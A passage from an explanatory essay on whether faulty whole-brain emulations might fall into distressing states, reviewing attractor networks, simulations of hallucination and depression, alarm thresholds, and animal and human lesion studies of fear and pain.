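Some networks get slightly worse with each fault, while others carry on as before until they switch to a different kind of activity. The fly model kept most of its accuracy when researchers halved its inhibition, but activity in the two-equation model of the cortex ran out of control when one type of inhibitory synapse was 10% too weak. An emulation that failed gradually would mostly lose functions, whereas one that switched could get stuck in a new state that might be unpleasant.

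### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system's performance declines gradually as damage grows. Artificial neural networks often degrade this way because they spread each memory over many connections and use each connection for many memories. Cutting one connection therefore slightly weakens many memories without deleting any.

Damaged networks can still make strange mistakes. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a network to convert a word's spelling into a pattern that stood for its meaning, and then damaged it. The damaged network sometimes settled on the meaning of a related word with a quite different spelling. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make similar mistakes, such as reading "river" as "ocean" (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). After severe damage,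 Hinton and Shallice's network could no longer identify the word, but its output still showed the word's category.

Damage to almost any part of the network produced the same mixture of errors. If emulations behave similarly, engineers won't be able to tell much about where a fault is from the type of error.

Damage in living brains can go unnoticed for years. Parkinson's disease kills the cells that supply the neuromodulator dopamine to circuits that control movement. By common estimates, patients have lost about half of these cells before anyone notices a tremor or a stiff arm. Until then, the surviving cells compensate by releasing more dopamine, and the cells that receive it become more sensitive. These adjustments take time. In 1982, several drug users in California injected a contaminated synthetic heroin that destroyed the same cells, and within days they could hardly move or speak,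 though they were awake and aware. The drug probably killed more cells than an ordinary patient has lost at diagnosis, but an emulation would resemble the drug users in having all its damage at once.

Marder's laboratory found a sharper kind of failure when it warmed the stomach circuit of living crabs. Warming affects every ion channel and synapse at once, so it is a fair stand-in for a systematic error. Between 7 and 23°C, the circuit's rhythm became about four times as fast, but the cells kept firing in the right order and at the same points in the cycle. A few degrees higher, the rhythm became irregular or stopped, which tests only up to 23°C would have given little reason to expect. The temperature at which the rhythm failed and the way it broke down varied between animals, and the rhythm returned when the circuit cooled.

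In both cases the failure was a loss of function. A network could end up in distress only if one of the states it can settle into is distressing.

### Attractors and states that nobody taught the network

An attractor is a pattern of activity to which a network returns after a small disturbance. The network's current activity is like the position of a ball on hilly ground. The ball rolls downhill and stops at the bottom of a valley, which is the attractor. The attractor's basin is all the ground from which the ball would roll into that valley. Noise shakes the ball, and a hard enough shake can send it over a ridge into another valley. Rolls (2021), in *Attractor cortical neurodynamics, schizophrenia, and depression*, measures the stability of an attractor by how long the network stays in it despite noise.

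The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that this picture is mathematically exact for a simple kind of network. For example, a network of 16 neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), can be taught three patterns. To keep the example small, the neurons come in eight pairs whose members always have the same state during training. The last row of the table is a pattern the network was never taught.

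| Pattern | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 | Pair 7 | Pair 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | On | On | On | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| B | On | On | Off | Off | On | On | Off | Off |
| C | On | Off | On | Off | On | Off | On | Off |
| Blend | On | On | On | Off | On | Off | Off | Off |

The strength of the connection between two neurons is the number of taught patterns in which they are in the same state minus the number in which they differ. Each neuron multiplies the state of every other neuron by the strength of the connection between them, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative. If you start the network in pattern A with any two neurons wrong, the others correct both, so the network can restore a memory that contains errors.

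The blend gives each neuron the state it has in most of the three patterns, and it is also stable. For example, a neuron in pair 4 is off in the blend. Its partner contributes −3 to its total, pair 5 contributes −6, and pairs 1 and 8 contribute −2 each. Pairs 2, 3, 6 and 7 contribute +2 each. The total is −5, so the neuron stays off, and every other neuron in the blend also keeps its state. Researchers call such patterns spurious states. This network has at least 14 stable states, including the three patterns it learned, their three reversals and eight blends of them.

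A neuron in a learned pattern can lose any six of its 15 connections and still keep the right state, but in the blend, a neuron in pair 4 can change state after losing only two. Missing connections would therefore tend to destroy this network's false states before its true ones. A small network with tidy patterns proves little about brains, but it shows that a network can have stable states that nobody put there, and that damage doesn't automatically make it more likely to settle into them.

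A copying error could push an emulation from one stable pattern of activity into another. It could also make a pattern more or less stable, or eliminate it. If engineers then corrected the error, the original patterns would become possible again, but the emulation might stay in the one it had entered. None of this requires plasticity, because the existing connections hold the pattern in place. An emulation with fixed synapses couldn't develop spasticity as a spinal patient does, but it could still get stuck in one pattern.

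A failure attractor is a stable abnormal pattern of activity that many different faults lead to. If a brain has a distressing failure attractor with a large basin, many kinds of copying error could lead to the same bad experience, even though each error looks harmless on its own.

### Pruning a network until it heard voices

Simulations of psychosis and depression are the closest anyone has come to looking for distress-like states in damaged networks. Hoffman and Dobscha (1989), in *Cortical Pruning and the Development of Schizophrenia*, noted that the frontal cortex keeps losing synapses well into adolescence. They suggested that a developmental process could explain the reduced frontal metabolism of many people with schizophrenia, which often begins around the end of adolescence.

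In 1997 the psychiatrists Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan tested what excessive pruning does to a network that recognises speech. The network had 148 units and a vocabulary of 30 words, and it received each word as a code for its sound. Forty of the units stored a trace of earlier input, so the network could use the earlier words in a sentence to guess an unclear one, much as people do in a noisy room. After training it on 256 sentences, each repeated 60 times, Hoffman and McGlashan tested it on 23 new sentences separated by pauses. They counted any word it output during a pause as a hallucination.

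They pruned the 1,600 connections that carried the stored trace back into the network, starting with the weakest. Removing up to about 65% of them improved recognition. Beyond that, performance declined, and when more than 77% were gone, the network began to output the word "won't" when nobody had spoken it. The word came after nouns that it could properly follow in a sentence, so the network was still applying what it had learned about word order.

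Researchers who later rebuilt the network found the same sequence. Recognition rose from 68% of words to a peak of 91% when 60% of the connections were gone, then fell as the false words appeared.

If all 1,600 connections were gone, the network would have no trace of the previous word and no basis for predicting the next. Hallucination therefore requires an intermediate amount of damage, enough to make the network process its input less reliably but not enough to stop it from making predictions. This simulation fits quite well with Mercier's idea that slight damage causes disturbance and heavy damage causes silence.

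Hoffman and McGlashan found that pruning connections produced hallucinations in their network but killing units did not, however they chose which units to kill. They concluded that hallucinating requires a fairly full set of neurons. If the same held for an emulation, missed synapses would be more likely than missing neurons to cause hallucinations.

The 77% figure overstates how many synapses a copy would have to miss before it hallucinated. Hoffman and McGlashan assumed that stronger connections consist of more synapses, so removing the weakest connections removes relatively few synapses. They estimated that the best-performing network corresponds to a normal adult brain, and that hallucinations begin after it loses about 20% of its synapses. Software that finds synapses in brain images probably misses small ones more often than large ones, so a poor reconstruction could lose synapses in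 roughly the same order, starting with those in the weakest connections.

The simulated hallucinations were also much simpler than real ones. Each was a single word that followed real speech, whereas patients usually hear whole phrases, often in silence. *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply* answers a critic who called the model too simple, and acknowledges that the model is small. A letter to the same journal, *Mechanisms of Hallucinations*, argued that the connections between the thalamus and the cortex matter more, because the brain has fewer of them to spare. If so, a small structured error in those connections could cause hallucinations like those the simulated network produced only after massive pruning.

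### Losing connections and losing interest

A different way of weakening connections gave a result closer to depression. In *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues (2024) trained artificial agents to navigate a small room. The agents earned a large reward for reaching a fixed goal and small rewards for optional extras scattered around the room, and they were penalized for touching a hazard. In some agents, every connection decayed continually at a rate proportional to its strength, so the strongest connections lost the most.

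The damaged agents still reached the main goal every time, and they settled on a strategy sooner than the healthy ones. But they collected only about one optional reward per trip, compared with nearly two for the healthy agents. When the researchers placed an agent one step away from an optional reward, the healthy agent valued the detour highly, while the damaged agent slightly preferred to skip it. The damaged agents also assigned lower values to everything. As the researchers moved the agents towards a hazard, the healthy ones lowered the value of going forward only at the last position, while the damaged ones did so two positions earlier.

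Chalmers and colleagues liken the lost interest to anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things, which is a main symptom of depression. They also cite a suggestion that a fall in expected value is comparable to fear. This second comparison is much weaker, because the agent has only one number for each action, and that number got smaller. An emulation that did its tasks but skipped anything optional might be miserable, but it might equally resemble the apathetic stroke patients who don't much mind.

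These agents learned a poorer strategy as their connections decayed, rather than falling into a different valley. So depression-like behaviour can also come from gradual decline. Reversing the decay restored the rewarding behaviour under some conditions.

### Depression as a stable state

Ramirez-Mahaluf and colleagues built a model in which something like depression is a separate state. The model has two areas of cortex, each with excitatory and inhibitory neurons. One represents the ventral anterior cingulate cortex, which is active when people feel sad and often overactive in depression. The other represents the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is active in deliberate thought. When active, each area excites the other's inhibitory neurons, so the network switches between emotional and cognitive processing.

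Excitatory neurons signal to one another with glutamate. To imitate depression, the researchers slowed the decay of glutamate in the cingulate area, as if the brain were clearing it too slowly. The cingulate then stayed active. Prefrontal activity no longer suppressed it, and the prefrontal area responded poorly to cognitive signals. Simulated antidepressants and electrical stimulation counteracted the excess activity.

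Fang and Yang (2023), in *Predictive neuromodulation of cingulo-frontal neural dynamics in major depressive disorder*, reuse a simplified version of this model to design a brain stimulator. A single number multiplies the excitatory input to the cingulate area. It is 1 in a healthy network and 1.25 in severe depression. Their equations are simple enough to solve by hand. Without the random noise and the other adjustment that Fang and Yang added, the excitatory neurons of the cingulate area have these steady firing rates, in spikes per second:

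| Strength of excitation in the cingulate | Quiet state | Tipping point | Active state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (healthy) | 0.7 | 10 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 5 | 29 |
| 1.15 | 1.4 | 4 | 30 |
| 1.25 (severe depression) | None | None | 31 |

If something pushes activity in the cingulate above the tipping point between the quiet and active states, it tends to climb to the active state, and otherwise it falls back to the quiet one. The full model, with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons in each area, has quiet firing rates of 0.5 to 1 and active rates of 25 to 30, close to those from the hand calculation.

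The active state also exists in the healthy network, and an error of 10 or 15% hardly changes it, but the error makes it easier to reach. With excitation 10% too strong, the push needed to reach the active state is less than half as large. At about 18%, the quiet state disappears, and the network becomes active without any push. The quiet firing rates are 0.7 spikes per second in the original and 1.1 in the copy, a small difference that is easy to miss in noisy recordings.

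Correcting the error wouldn't end the episode either. If an engineer reset 1.25 to 1, the network would stay in its active state, firing at 26 spikes per second, until a strong enough signal from the prefrontal area shut it down. Restarting the emulation from a saved healthy state would probably work better than repairing it while it runs.

### A system for disappointment

Rolls (2016), in *A non-reward attractor theory of depression*, locates depression in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, part of the underside of the frontal lobe. The theory starts from recordings in monkeys. When a monkey licked a tube expecting fruit juice and got salt water, certain neurons started firing about a second later, and some were still firing when the next trial began 8 to 10 seconds after that. They didn't respond to salt water the monkey expected, so they were signalling the missing reward rather than the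 taste. Rolls and Deco (2016), in *Non-reward neural mechanisms in the orbitofrontal cortex*, report that such cells made up 3.5% of the neurons tested.

Rolls and Deco simulated a circuit that could produce this response, using 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. A group of reward neurons starts firing when the animal expects a reward and, through the inhibitory neurons, suppresses a group of non-reward neurons. The synapses among the reward neurons gradually weaken with use. If the reward arrives, it keeps the group firing. If it doesn't, the group's firing fades and the inhibition lifts. Random activity is then enough to set off the non-reward neurons, which keep one another firing, so disappointment in this model is a form of what Jackson called release.

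Rolls proposes that in depression this system is easier to trigger and fires for longer. It then activates areas for language and attention, which sustain thoughts about the loss and excite the system again, so a response that should last seconds can last for months. He also suggests that mania is close to the opposite, with too much sensitivity to reward and too little to its absence. If so, an error in the balance between the two systems could produce either state, depending on which system it favored.

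Rolls identifies which changes to the circuit would matter but gives no figure for how large they would have to be. Stronger excitation through NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor, would make the firing state more stable, and weaker inhibition would make the quiet state less stable.

The closest measurements come from a simulation of schizophrenia that Rolls describes in his 2021 review. The network had 500 neurons, including two groups of 40 that could each hold a memory by continuing to fire. Reducing the NMDA currents by 4.5% often made a memory fade within seconds. Reducing inhibition by 9% often made a group start firing with no input. With both changes, the network moved between the quiet state and the two memories over a 60-second run.

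These are systematic errors of a size a modeller could easily make. One removed an activity and the other added one. Smaller networks are noisier, so a brain-sized network should be steadier. Rolls reports that noise still had noticeable effects in simulations with several thousand neurons, but nobody knows how much of that effect would remain in a network of billions.

Brain scans give the depression theory some support. In 421 depressed patients, activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex was more closely linked to activity in regions concerned with language and the sense of self than it was in 488 healthy people. The medial part, which responds to rewards, had weaker links with memory regions in the patients. *Roles of the medial and lateral orbitofrontal cortex in major depression* (Zhang, Rolls and colleagues, 2024) reviews further evidence for this contrast. But we can't tell from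 correlated activity in two regions whether either is in an attractor. The pattern would look much the same if depression were a slow drift with no attractors.

### Whether patients get stuck

Marten Scheffer, an ecologist who studies how lakes and forests suddenly change state, has worked with psychiatrists and psychologists to apply the same mathematics to mental illness. *A Dynamical Systems View of Psychiatric Disorders* (Scheffer et al., 2024) proposes that a disorder can be a stable state alongside health, and that feedback loops keep a person in it. For example, low mood disturbs sleep, and poor sleep lowers mood further. On this view, health is like a valley that is wide and deep in a resilient person. When the valley gets shallower, the person should recover more slowly from small upsets, a warning sign known as critical slowing down.

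Van de Leemput and colleagues (2014) looked for this sign in 535 people from the general population and 93 depressed patients, who rated their emotions several times a day. Feelings at one moment predicted feelings at the next more strongly in people whose symptoms later changed more. Wichers and colleagues (2016) followed one man for 239 days while he reduced his antidepressants, and the sign grew stronger before he relapsed. Later studies of larger groups of patients gave mixed results. Many relapses came without the sign, and it sometimes appeared when no relapse followed.

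The duration of depression is also ambiguous evidence. In a Dutch population survey, Spijker and colleagues (2002) found that half of depressive episodes ended within three months and about a fifth lasted more than two years. You'd expect a valley to produce episodes that persist long after their trigger and then lift, but triggers such as unemployment or chronic pain often persist too.

If depression were a distinct state, people should also fall into two groups, depressed and not depressed, with few in between. Haslam and colleagues (2020) pooled studies that tested this for many psychological conditions, and results favouring a continuous range outnumbered those favouring separate groups by about five to one. This counts against a single depressed state that is the same in every brain. But each person could still have two distinct states, and if those states differed from person to person,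 the population would look continuous.

Treatments that disrupt brain activity are another test. Rolls suggests that electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a brief seizure under anaesthetic, may push the brain out of its depressed state. It is among the most effective treatments for severe depression, but it usually takes several sessions over weeks, and many patients relapse afterwards. This looks more like gradual change in the network than a single push out of a stable state. Fang and Yang note that continuous deep brain stimulation did well in early unblinded trials but gave inconsistent results in later randomised, blinded ones.

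Two-state behaviour has much better support in epilepsy than in depression. Seizures often start abruptly, without a matching change in the outside world, and recordings from before and after the onset look very different. Depression may involve attractors in some patients, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally does.

### What makes a state a sad one

In the healthy version of the cingulate model, the two areas have the same equations and connection strengths, so only their labels associate one of them with sadness. If you swapped the labels, the 25% error would produce the same firing rates, but the network would be described as stuck in deliberate thought. Ramirez-Mahaluf and colleagues chose the labels based on brain scans of sad and depressed people. That is a reasonable way to model depression, but it means that although the model can show how a network gets stuck, it can't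 show that being stuck is unpleasant.

The same symmetry suggests that systematic errors may be less biased towards sadness than the simulation implies. The model gets stuck in its sad state because the error is confined to one area. If a modeller made glutamate decay too slowly everywhere, both areas would gain equally, and whichever became slightly more active would probably dominate.

Rolls has firmer grounds for his label, since the monkeys' neurons did respond to disappointment. But those neurons also normally make the animal change its choice after an error. People with a damaged orbitofrontal cortex keep making choices that are no longer rewarded. So an emulation whose non-reward neurons kept firing might be in despair, or it might only keep changing its choices.

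The size of the basins matters even more than their labels. If 1% of all possible disturbances led to a depressed state and 60% to a seizure, errors would rarely cause depression, however deep that valley is. Nobody has measured these proportions in a whole brain, living or simulated. Counting the valleys doesn't help, because the combined basins of the 11 untaught states in the 16-neuron network could be large or small. Modellers can estimate basin sizes in a small network by starting it from thousands of random states and recording where it ends up. If they did this with an accurate emulation, some of the runs might be distressing for the emulation.

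These proportions would also depend on how easily alarm circuits have evolved to trigger and on the size of the errors. The states that many different disturbances can easily produce appear to involve little or no experience. Any human brain can have a seizure, which is why electroconvulsive therapy works on people without epilepsy. Low blood sugar, low sodium, head injury and alcohol withdrawal can all cause one. Deep anaesthesia, severe cold and lack of oxygen can all lead to burst suppression, in which the cortex is silent except for brief bursts of activity and the patient is unconscious. Seizures and burst suppression fit the definition of a failure attractor better than depression does, and they correspond respectively to the runaway and silent states of simple network models.

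Depression can follow strokes in many parts of the brain, which might suggest that it is also a failure attractor, though much post-stroke depression is probably a reaction to disability.

Delirium is the best candidate for a distressing failure attractor. It is a state of confusion and disturbed attention, often with hallucinations. Infections, surgery, organ failure and many drugs can cause it. Like systematic errors, these causes act on the whole brain at once, and some of the drugs cause delirium by blocking acetylcholine, a neuromodulator that early emulations may lack entirely. In *The Delirium Experience*, Breitbart, Gibson and Tremblay (2002) interviewed 101 cancer patients who had recovered from delirium. About half remembered the episode, and those patients rated their distress at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4.

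Delirium may not be a single state, since some patients are agitated, others barely move, and many alternate between the two within a day. Doctors often overlook delirium in patients who barely move, because these patients are easy to mistake for calm ones.

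## Whether fear and pain are held in check by default

How often a faulty emulation would end up in distress depends partly on how easily fear, anxiety and pain are triggered. If the circuits that produce them are always ready to fire and the rest of the brain holds them back, an error outside those circuits could cause distress by weakening the restraint, which may come from many places. If the circuits instead depend on strong input from elsewhere, most errors would make them less active.

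### Why healthy alarms go off too often

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) offers an evolutionary explanation for why healthy people panic, cough and feel pain when nothing is seriously wrong. It makes sense to build smoke detectors that are too sensitive, because a false alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance but a missed fire can kill a family, and the same trade-off applies to the body's defences.

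Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories if there is a lion. If the chance of a lion is p, the average loss from staying is 10,000 × p calories, so running is better whenever p is above 100/10,000, or 1%. In general, an alarm should go off when the chance of danger exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

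Nesse's conclusion that 99% of the responses in this example will be false alarms is true only of noises right at the threshold. The animal also runs from a roar, which almost certainly comes from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. The 1% threshold is also correct only if running away always works. If running prevents only half the loss, it saves 5,000 calories and the threshold rises to 2%. Even so, an animal that follows the rule will run from a great many harmless noises.

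An emulation would inherit the original brain's thresholds for fear and pain but not its dangers, so nearly all of its alarms would be false. Nesse uses the smoke detector principle to explain why doctors can often block anxiety, cough or fever with drugs without doing harm. Occasionally the harm is serious, as when a patient whose cough has been suppressed too far after surgery develops pneumonia. Turning down an emulation's alarms might be safer, if modellers could do it without damaging other abilities.

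### What errors do to a sensitive alarm

Suppose a circuit combines all the evidence of danger into a single reading. When there is no danger, the readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A real danger raises the average to 5. The alarm goes off whenever a reading is above 2, so false alarms are much more likely than misses, as the smoke detector principle requires. These numbers are made up to show how different errors would affect the same alarm.

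| Error in the copy | False alarms when nothing is wrong | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Noise doubled | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Every reading 1 too high | 15.9% | 0.003% |
| Every reading 1 too low | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Every reading half as strong | 0.003% | 15.9% |

In the original, the threshold is two standard deviations above the average reading. Doubling the noise reduces that gap to one standard deviation and makes false alarms seven times as common. Raising every reading by one of the original standard deviations, as weaker inhibition might, increases false alarms by the same amount. Halving every reading, as weaker excitation might, almost eliminates them.

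Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If half of all copies have readings 1 too high and the other half have readings 1 too low, the average rate of false alarms is 8%, 3.5 times the rate in the original. The alarm is normally silent nearly all the time, so an error has much more room to increase false alarms than to reduce them. On this model, errors with no bias in either direction would still cause more distress on average.

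The same arithmetic applies to anything a brain does rarely. Suppose a circuit for joy goes off only when its reading is above 3, because missing a treat is less dangerous than missing a lion. In the original brain, the fear circuit then goes off by mistake 2.3% of the time and the joy circuit 0.13%, a ratio of 17 to 1. With the noise doubled, the figures are 15.9% and 6.7%, or 2.4 to 1. So the noisy copy has far more unprompted fear and joy than the original, in a more even mixture. When doctors stimulated scattered points in patients' brains, unpleasant emotions also outnumbered pleasant ones, perhaps by about two to one.

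A false alarm might also last longer in a faulty emulation. An animal that runs from a harmless noise soon stops, because it looks around and sees no predator. If a fault in the circuit causes the alarm, looking around doesn't stop it.

### Rage in cats without a cortex

In this model, the readings come from outside the alarm. But some alarm circuits seem to need very little input, because they become active as soon as other parts of the brain stop inhibiting them. This is an example of what Jackson described as release.

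The classic evidence comes from a 1925 experiment in which the physiologists Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton removed the cortex of cats under anaesthetic. As the anaesthetic wore off, the cats arched their backs, lashed their tails, snarled, clawed and tried to bite, although nobody was provoking them. Their hair stood on end and their blood pressure rose. Cannon and Britton called this "sham rage", but the behaviour alone doesn't settle whether the cats felt anything.

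Philip Bard, who worked with Cannon, removed further parts of the brain to find the source of the rage. In 1928 he reported that the rage survived the removal of everything in front of the rear half of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. When he removed the rear half as well, the organised rage disappeared. So a fairly small piece of tissue can produce the whole display once the rest of the forebrain is gone.

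Twenty years later, Bard and Vernon Mountcastle removed only the neocortex, the large outer sheet that makes up most of the cortex, and left older structures such as the amygdala in place. These cats were unusually placid and hard to provoke. They became savage only after further operations damaged some of the older structures. The restraint on rage therefore doesn't come from the cortex as a whole, and losing a great deal of cortex can make an animal calmer.

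A frontal injury can produce both effects in the same person. *Injuries to the Head Illustrating Functions of the Cortex* (Gordon, 1923) describes a man with a severe wound in the middle of his frontal lobes who laughed, cried and lost his temper easily. When nothing aroused him, he was dull and apathetic and didn't notice things around him. His injury made his emotions easier to trigger but didn't make them constant.

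Gordon, a neurologist for Britain's Ministry of Pensions, agreed with Jackson that damage affects the highest functions first. He wrote that an angry word is enough to disturb the top of the hierarchy, but that disturbing the bottom takes "a crowbar". If he was right, errors throughout an emulation would damage the systems that restrain fear and pain before the systems that produce them, which would be a strong reason to expect distress from moderate errors. But Gordon tended to explain symptoms as a release from control. He thought that epileptic fits after a head injury were caused by the loss of controlling cells, so he expected that cutting out a scar in the cortex would only make them worse. Surgeons now remove such tissue, and many of their patients stop having seizures.

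### The brain's control over pain

The brain also controls how much pain information reaches it. Some fibres running from the brainstem to the spinal cord inhibit the cells that pass pain signals upwards. In 1969 the psychologist David Reynolds was able to operate on rats' abdomens without a chemical anaesthetic by stimulating the periaqueductal grey, a region in the middle of the brainstem. Patrick Wall had already cooled the spinal cords of cats to block signals from the brain, and found that cells below the block responded more strongly to stimulation of the skin. This suggests that the brain normally keeps those cells partly suppressed.

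A second kind of restraint operates within the spinal cord. In 1989 Tony Yaksh injected rats near the spinal cord with a small dose of strychnine, which blocks the receptors for an inhibitory transmitter called glycine. With this inhibition blocked, the rats reacted to light brushing of their fur as if it hurt, although nothing had damaged their skin or nerves.

This is the closest experiment to an emulation whose inhibitory synapses are too weak, although a drug that blocks receptors has a much larger effect than a 5% error. It also doesn't show that the rats were in pain when nobody touched them, since their alarm still needed some input, even if only an ordinary touch.

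Not every fibre from the brainstem suppresses pain. In the region that sends many of these fibres, Howard Fields and his colleagues found "off-cells", which stop firing just before a rat flicks its tail away from heat, and "on-cells", which start firing at the same moment. Off-cells suppress pain and on-cells seem to enhance it. A copy that loses the whole pathway loses both, so it won't necessarily feel more pain, but losing only the off-cells would be much worse.

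### Helplessness as the unlearned response

Research on helplessness has described in some detail a mechanism that limits distress. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each of these dogs had a partner that received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Later, the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks quickly learned to escape new ones by jumping a low barrier, but most of their partners didn't. Seligman and Maier concluded that the partners had learned that nothing they did made any difference, and called this learned helplessness.

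Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, wrote that the original theory of learned helplessness "got it backwards". They argued that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that what animals learn is that they have control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe the brain circuit that led them to this view, based mostly on experiments on male rats.

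Whether or not a rat can stop a shock, the shock excites its dorsal raphe nucleus, a brainstem structure of about 30,000 cells. Around a third of these cells release serotonin, a neuromodulator that in this case increases fear and inhibits escape. If the rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, part of its medial prefrontal cortex also becomes active and excites inhibitory cells in the raphe, which quieten the serotonin cells.

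Maier's laboratory silenced the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn it, but afterwards they were as fearful and passive as rats without control. When the researchers activated the prefrontal cortex during shocks that rats couldn't stop, the rats later behaved as if they had been in control. Damage to the raphe also prevented helplessness.

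A faulty emulation might lose this brake or reverse it. The prefrontal fibres are excitatory, and they inhibit the raphe only because they contact inhibitory cells there. If tracing software missed those contacts, the copy would have no brake. If it joined the fibres to the serotonin cells instead, the prefrontal cortex would excite the cells it normally inhibits.

But silencing the prefrontal cortex had no effect on rats that received no shocks. Helplessness is the default response to something bad that goes on for a long time, so the same fault in an emulation would matter only if something else was already distressing it. The prefrontal cortex also doesn't hold back every kind of distress. Rats lose some of their preference for sugar water after shocks whether or not they could control them, and their stress hormones rise equally in both cases.

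Control over the shocks protected male rats but not females, even though the females turned the wheel just as well. Baratta and colleagues link this to a longer-lasting release of dopamine in the females' prefrontal cortex. When they blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, control protected females too. So a modest change in one neuromodulator was enough to determine whether the brake worked, and early emulations may leave out neuromodulators altogether.

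### Stress without a stressor

Brosschot, Verkuil and Thayer (2018), in *Generalized Unsafety Theory of Stress*, go much further than the work on rats. They argue that the stress response is always on and that the prefrontal cortex suppresses it only while the brain perceives safety. If information about safety is missing, the response appears even without a threat, as Jackson's principle of release predicts. They use this to explain why lonely people, for example, have prolonged stress responses when nothing is threatening them. They also think that poor physical fitness can release the response, because the brain uses the state of the body as a sign of safety.

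If this theory is right, an early emulation could be permanently stressed even if every synapse were correct. It might have no realistic body and no familiar surroundings or people, and so lack nearly everything that signals safety to a human brain. Errors in the prefrontal cortex or in the senses would make the stress worse.

Much of the evidence for the theory is indirect. Lonely people may have prolonged stress because they worry or because other people treat them badly, and it's hard to show that no stressor is present. *Polyvagal Theory* (2022), which also draws on Jackson, disputes the theory's central claim. It treats safety as the normal state, which a circuit actively supports, and holds that the brain must detect a threat before the older defensive pathways take over. On this view, a copy that received no information at all could be calm.

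People who float in dark, quiet tanks of warm salt water are an imperfect test, because they have very little input of any kind. In 2018, Justin Feinstein and his colleagues had 50 people with anxiety or stress-related disorders float for an hour, and their anxiety fell. But the volunteers knew they were safe and could get out, and an hour is short. In experiments at McGill University in the 1950s, students were paid well to lie in a small room with goggles and padded sleeves, but many found it so unpleasant that they quit within two or three days.

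Brosschot and colleagues also describe the default stress response as largely unconscious. They measure it by heart rate, blood pressure and hormones, all of which can be raised in people who don't feel distressed. So even if a copy's stress circuits were permanently active, its experience might not be as bad as the activity suggests.

### Veterans who were protected by their injuries

Koenigs, Huey and colleagues (2008), in *Focal brain damage protects against post-traumatic stress disorder in combat veterans*, found that veterans who had lost part of the prefrontal cortex were less likely to have post-traumatic stress disorder. If the prefrontal cortex normally holds fear back, these veterans should have been more fearful. The study compared 193 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 52 who had been in combat but had no brain injury. People with post-traumatic stress disorder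 relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and are constantly on edge.

| Group | Veterans | Ever had the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| No brain injury | 52 | 48% |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 133 | 40% |
| Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 40 | 18% |
| Damage to the amygdala | 15 | 0% |

The usual theory was that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, inhibits the amygdala. Koenigs and colleagues point out that if losing this inhibition caused the disorder, damage to this area should have made the disorder more common. They suggest that some connections from the prefrontal cortex excite the amygdala while others inhibit it, as animal studies indicate, so cutting all of them at once might reduce fear overall.

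The amygdala result is hard to explain by combat exposure or by temporal lobe damage in general. The brain-injured veterans had seen more combat than the others, which should have raised their rates of the disorder. Among 28 veterans with wounds in nearby parts of the temporal lobe that spared the amygdala, 32% had had it. But the amygdala group had only 15 people. If the true rate were 18%, as in the prefrontal group, a sample of that size would contain no cases about one time in 20.

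Siddiqi, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *A potential neuromodulation target for PTSD in Veterans*, reanalysed data from the same veterans. Four of the 15 with amygdala damage had some symptoms, though too few for a diagnosis. PTSD was less common among veterans with penetrating head wounds in general (32%) than among uninjured veterans (47%). The protective wounds were in many different areas, but these tended to be connected to the same network, which includes the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. When the researchers left out the amygdala cases, the network looked almost the same.

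Siddiqi and colleagues' map also contained areas whose damage seemed to make the disorder more likely, but that pattern disappeared when they checked the two halves of the data separately. If the brain constantly restrained fear, some of the 193 wounds might have been expected to release it, but none reliably did.

These findings are evidence against a simple theory of release, but they concern one disorder, which depends on reliving a memory. The three groups of injured veterans in the table had similar rates of other anxiety disorders, between 13% and 22%. The veterans' wounds destroyed whole patches of tissue, as a structured error would. Mild, diffuse brain injuries from accidents are more like an error scattered throughout a copy, and patients with these injuries had more distress than patients with other injuries.

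### Losing the amygdala

The amygdala has long seemed to trigger fear. The best-known evidence comes from a woman called S.M., whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides of her brain by Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a 2026 review, describes a profound absence of fear in S.M., although she can still be happy or angry. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* (Korn, Vunder and colleagues, 2017) found reduced anxiety in people with amygdala damage when they had to weigh a reward against a threat. An emulation that lacked only the amygdala might therefore be hard to frighten.

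*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013) reports an experiment in which three patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel as if they are suffocating. The researchers expected the patients to stay calm, because the amygdala of a mouse can detect carbon dioxide directly and produce fear. But all three had panic attacks. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), the feeling was new to them, and only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers panicked.

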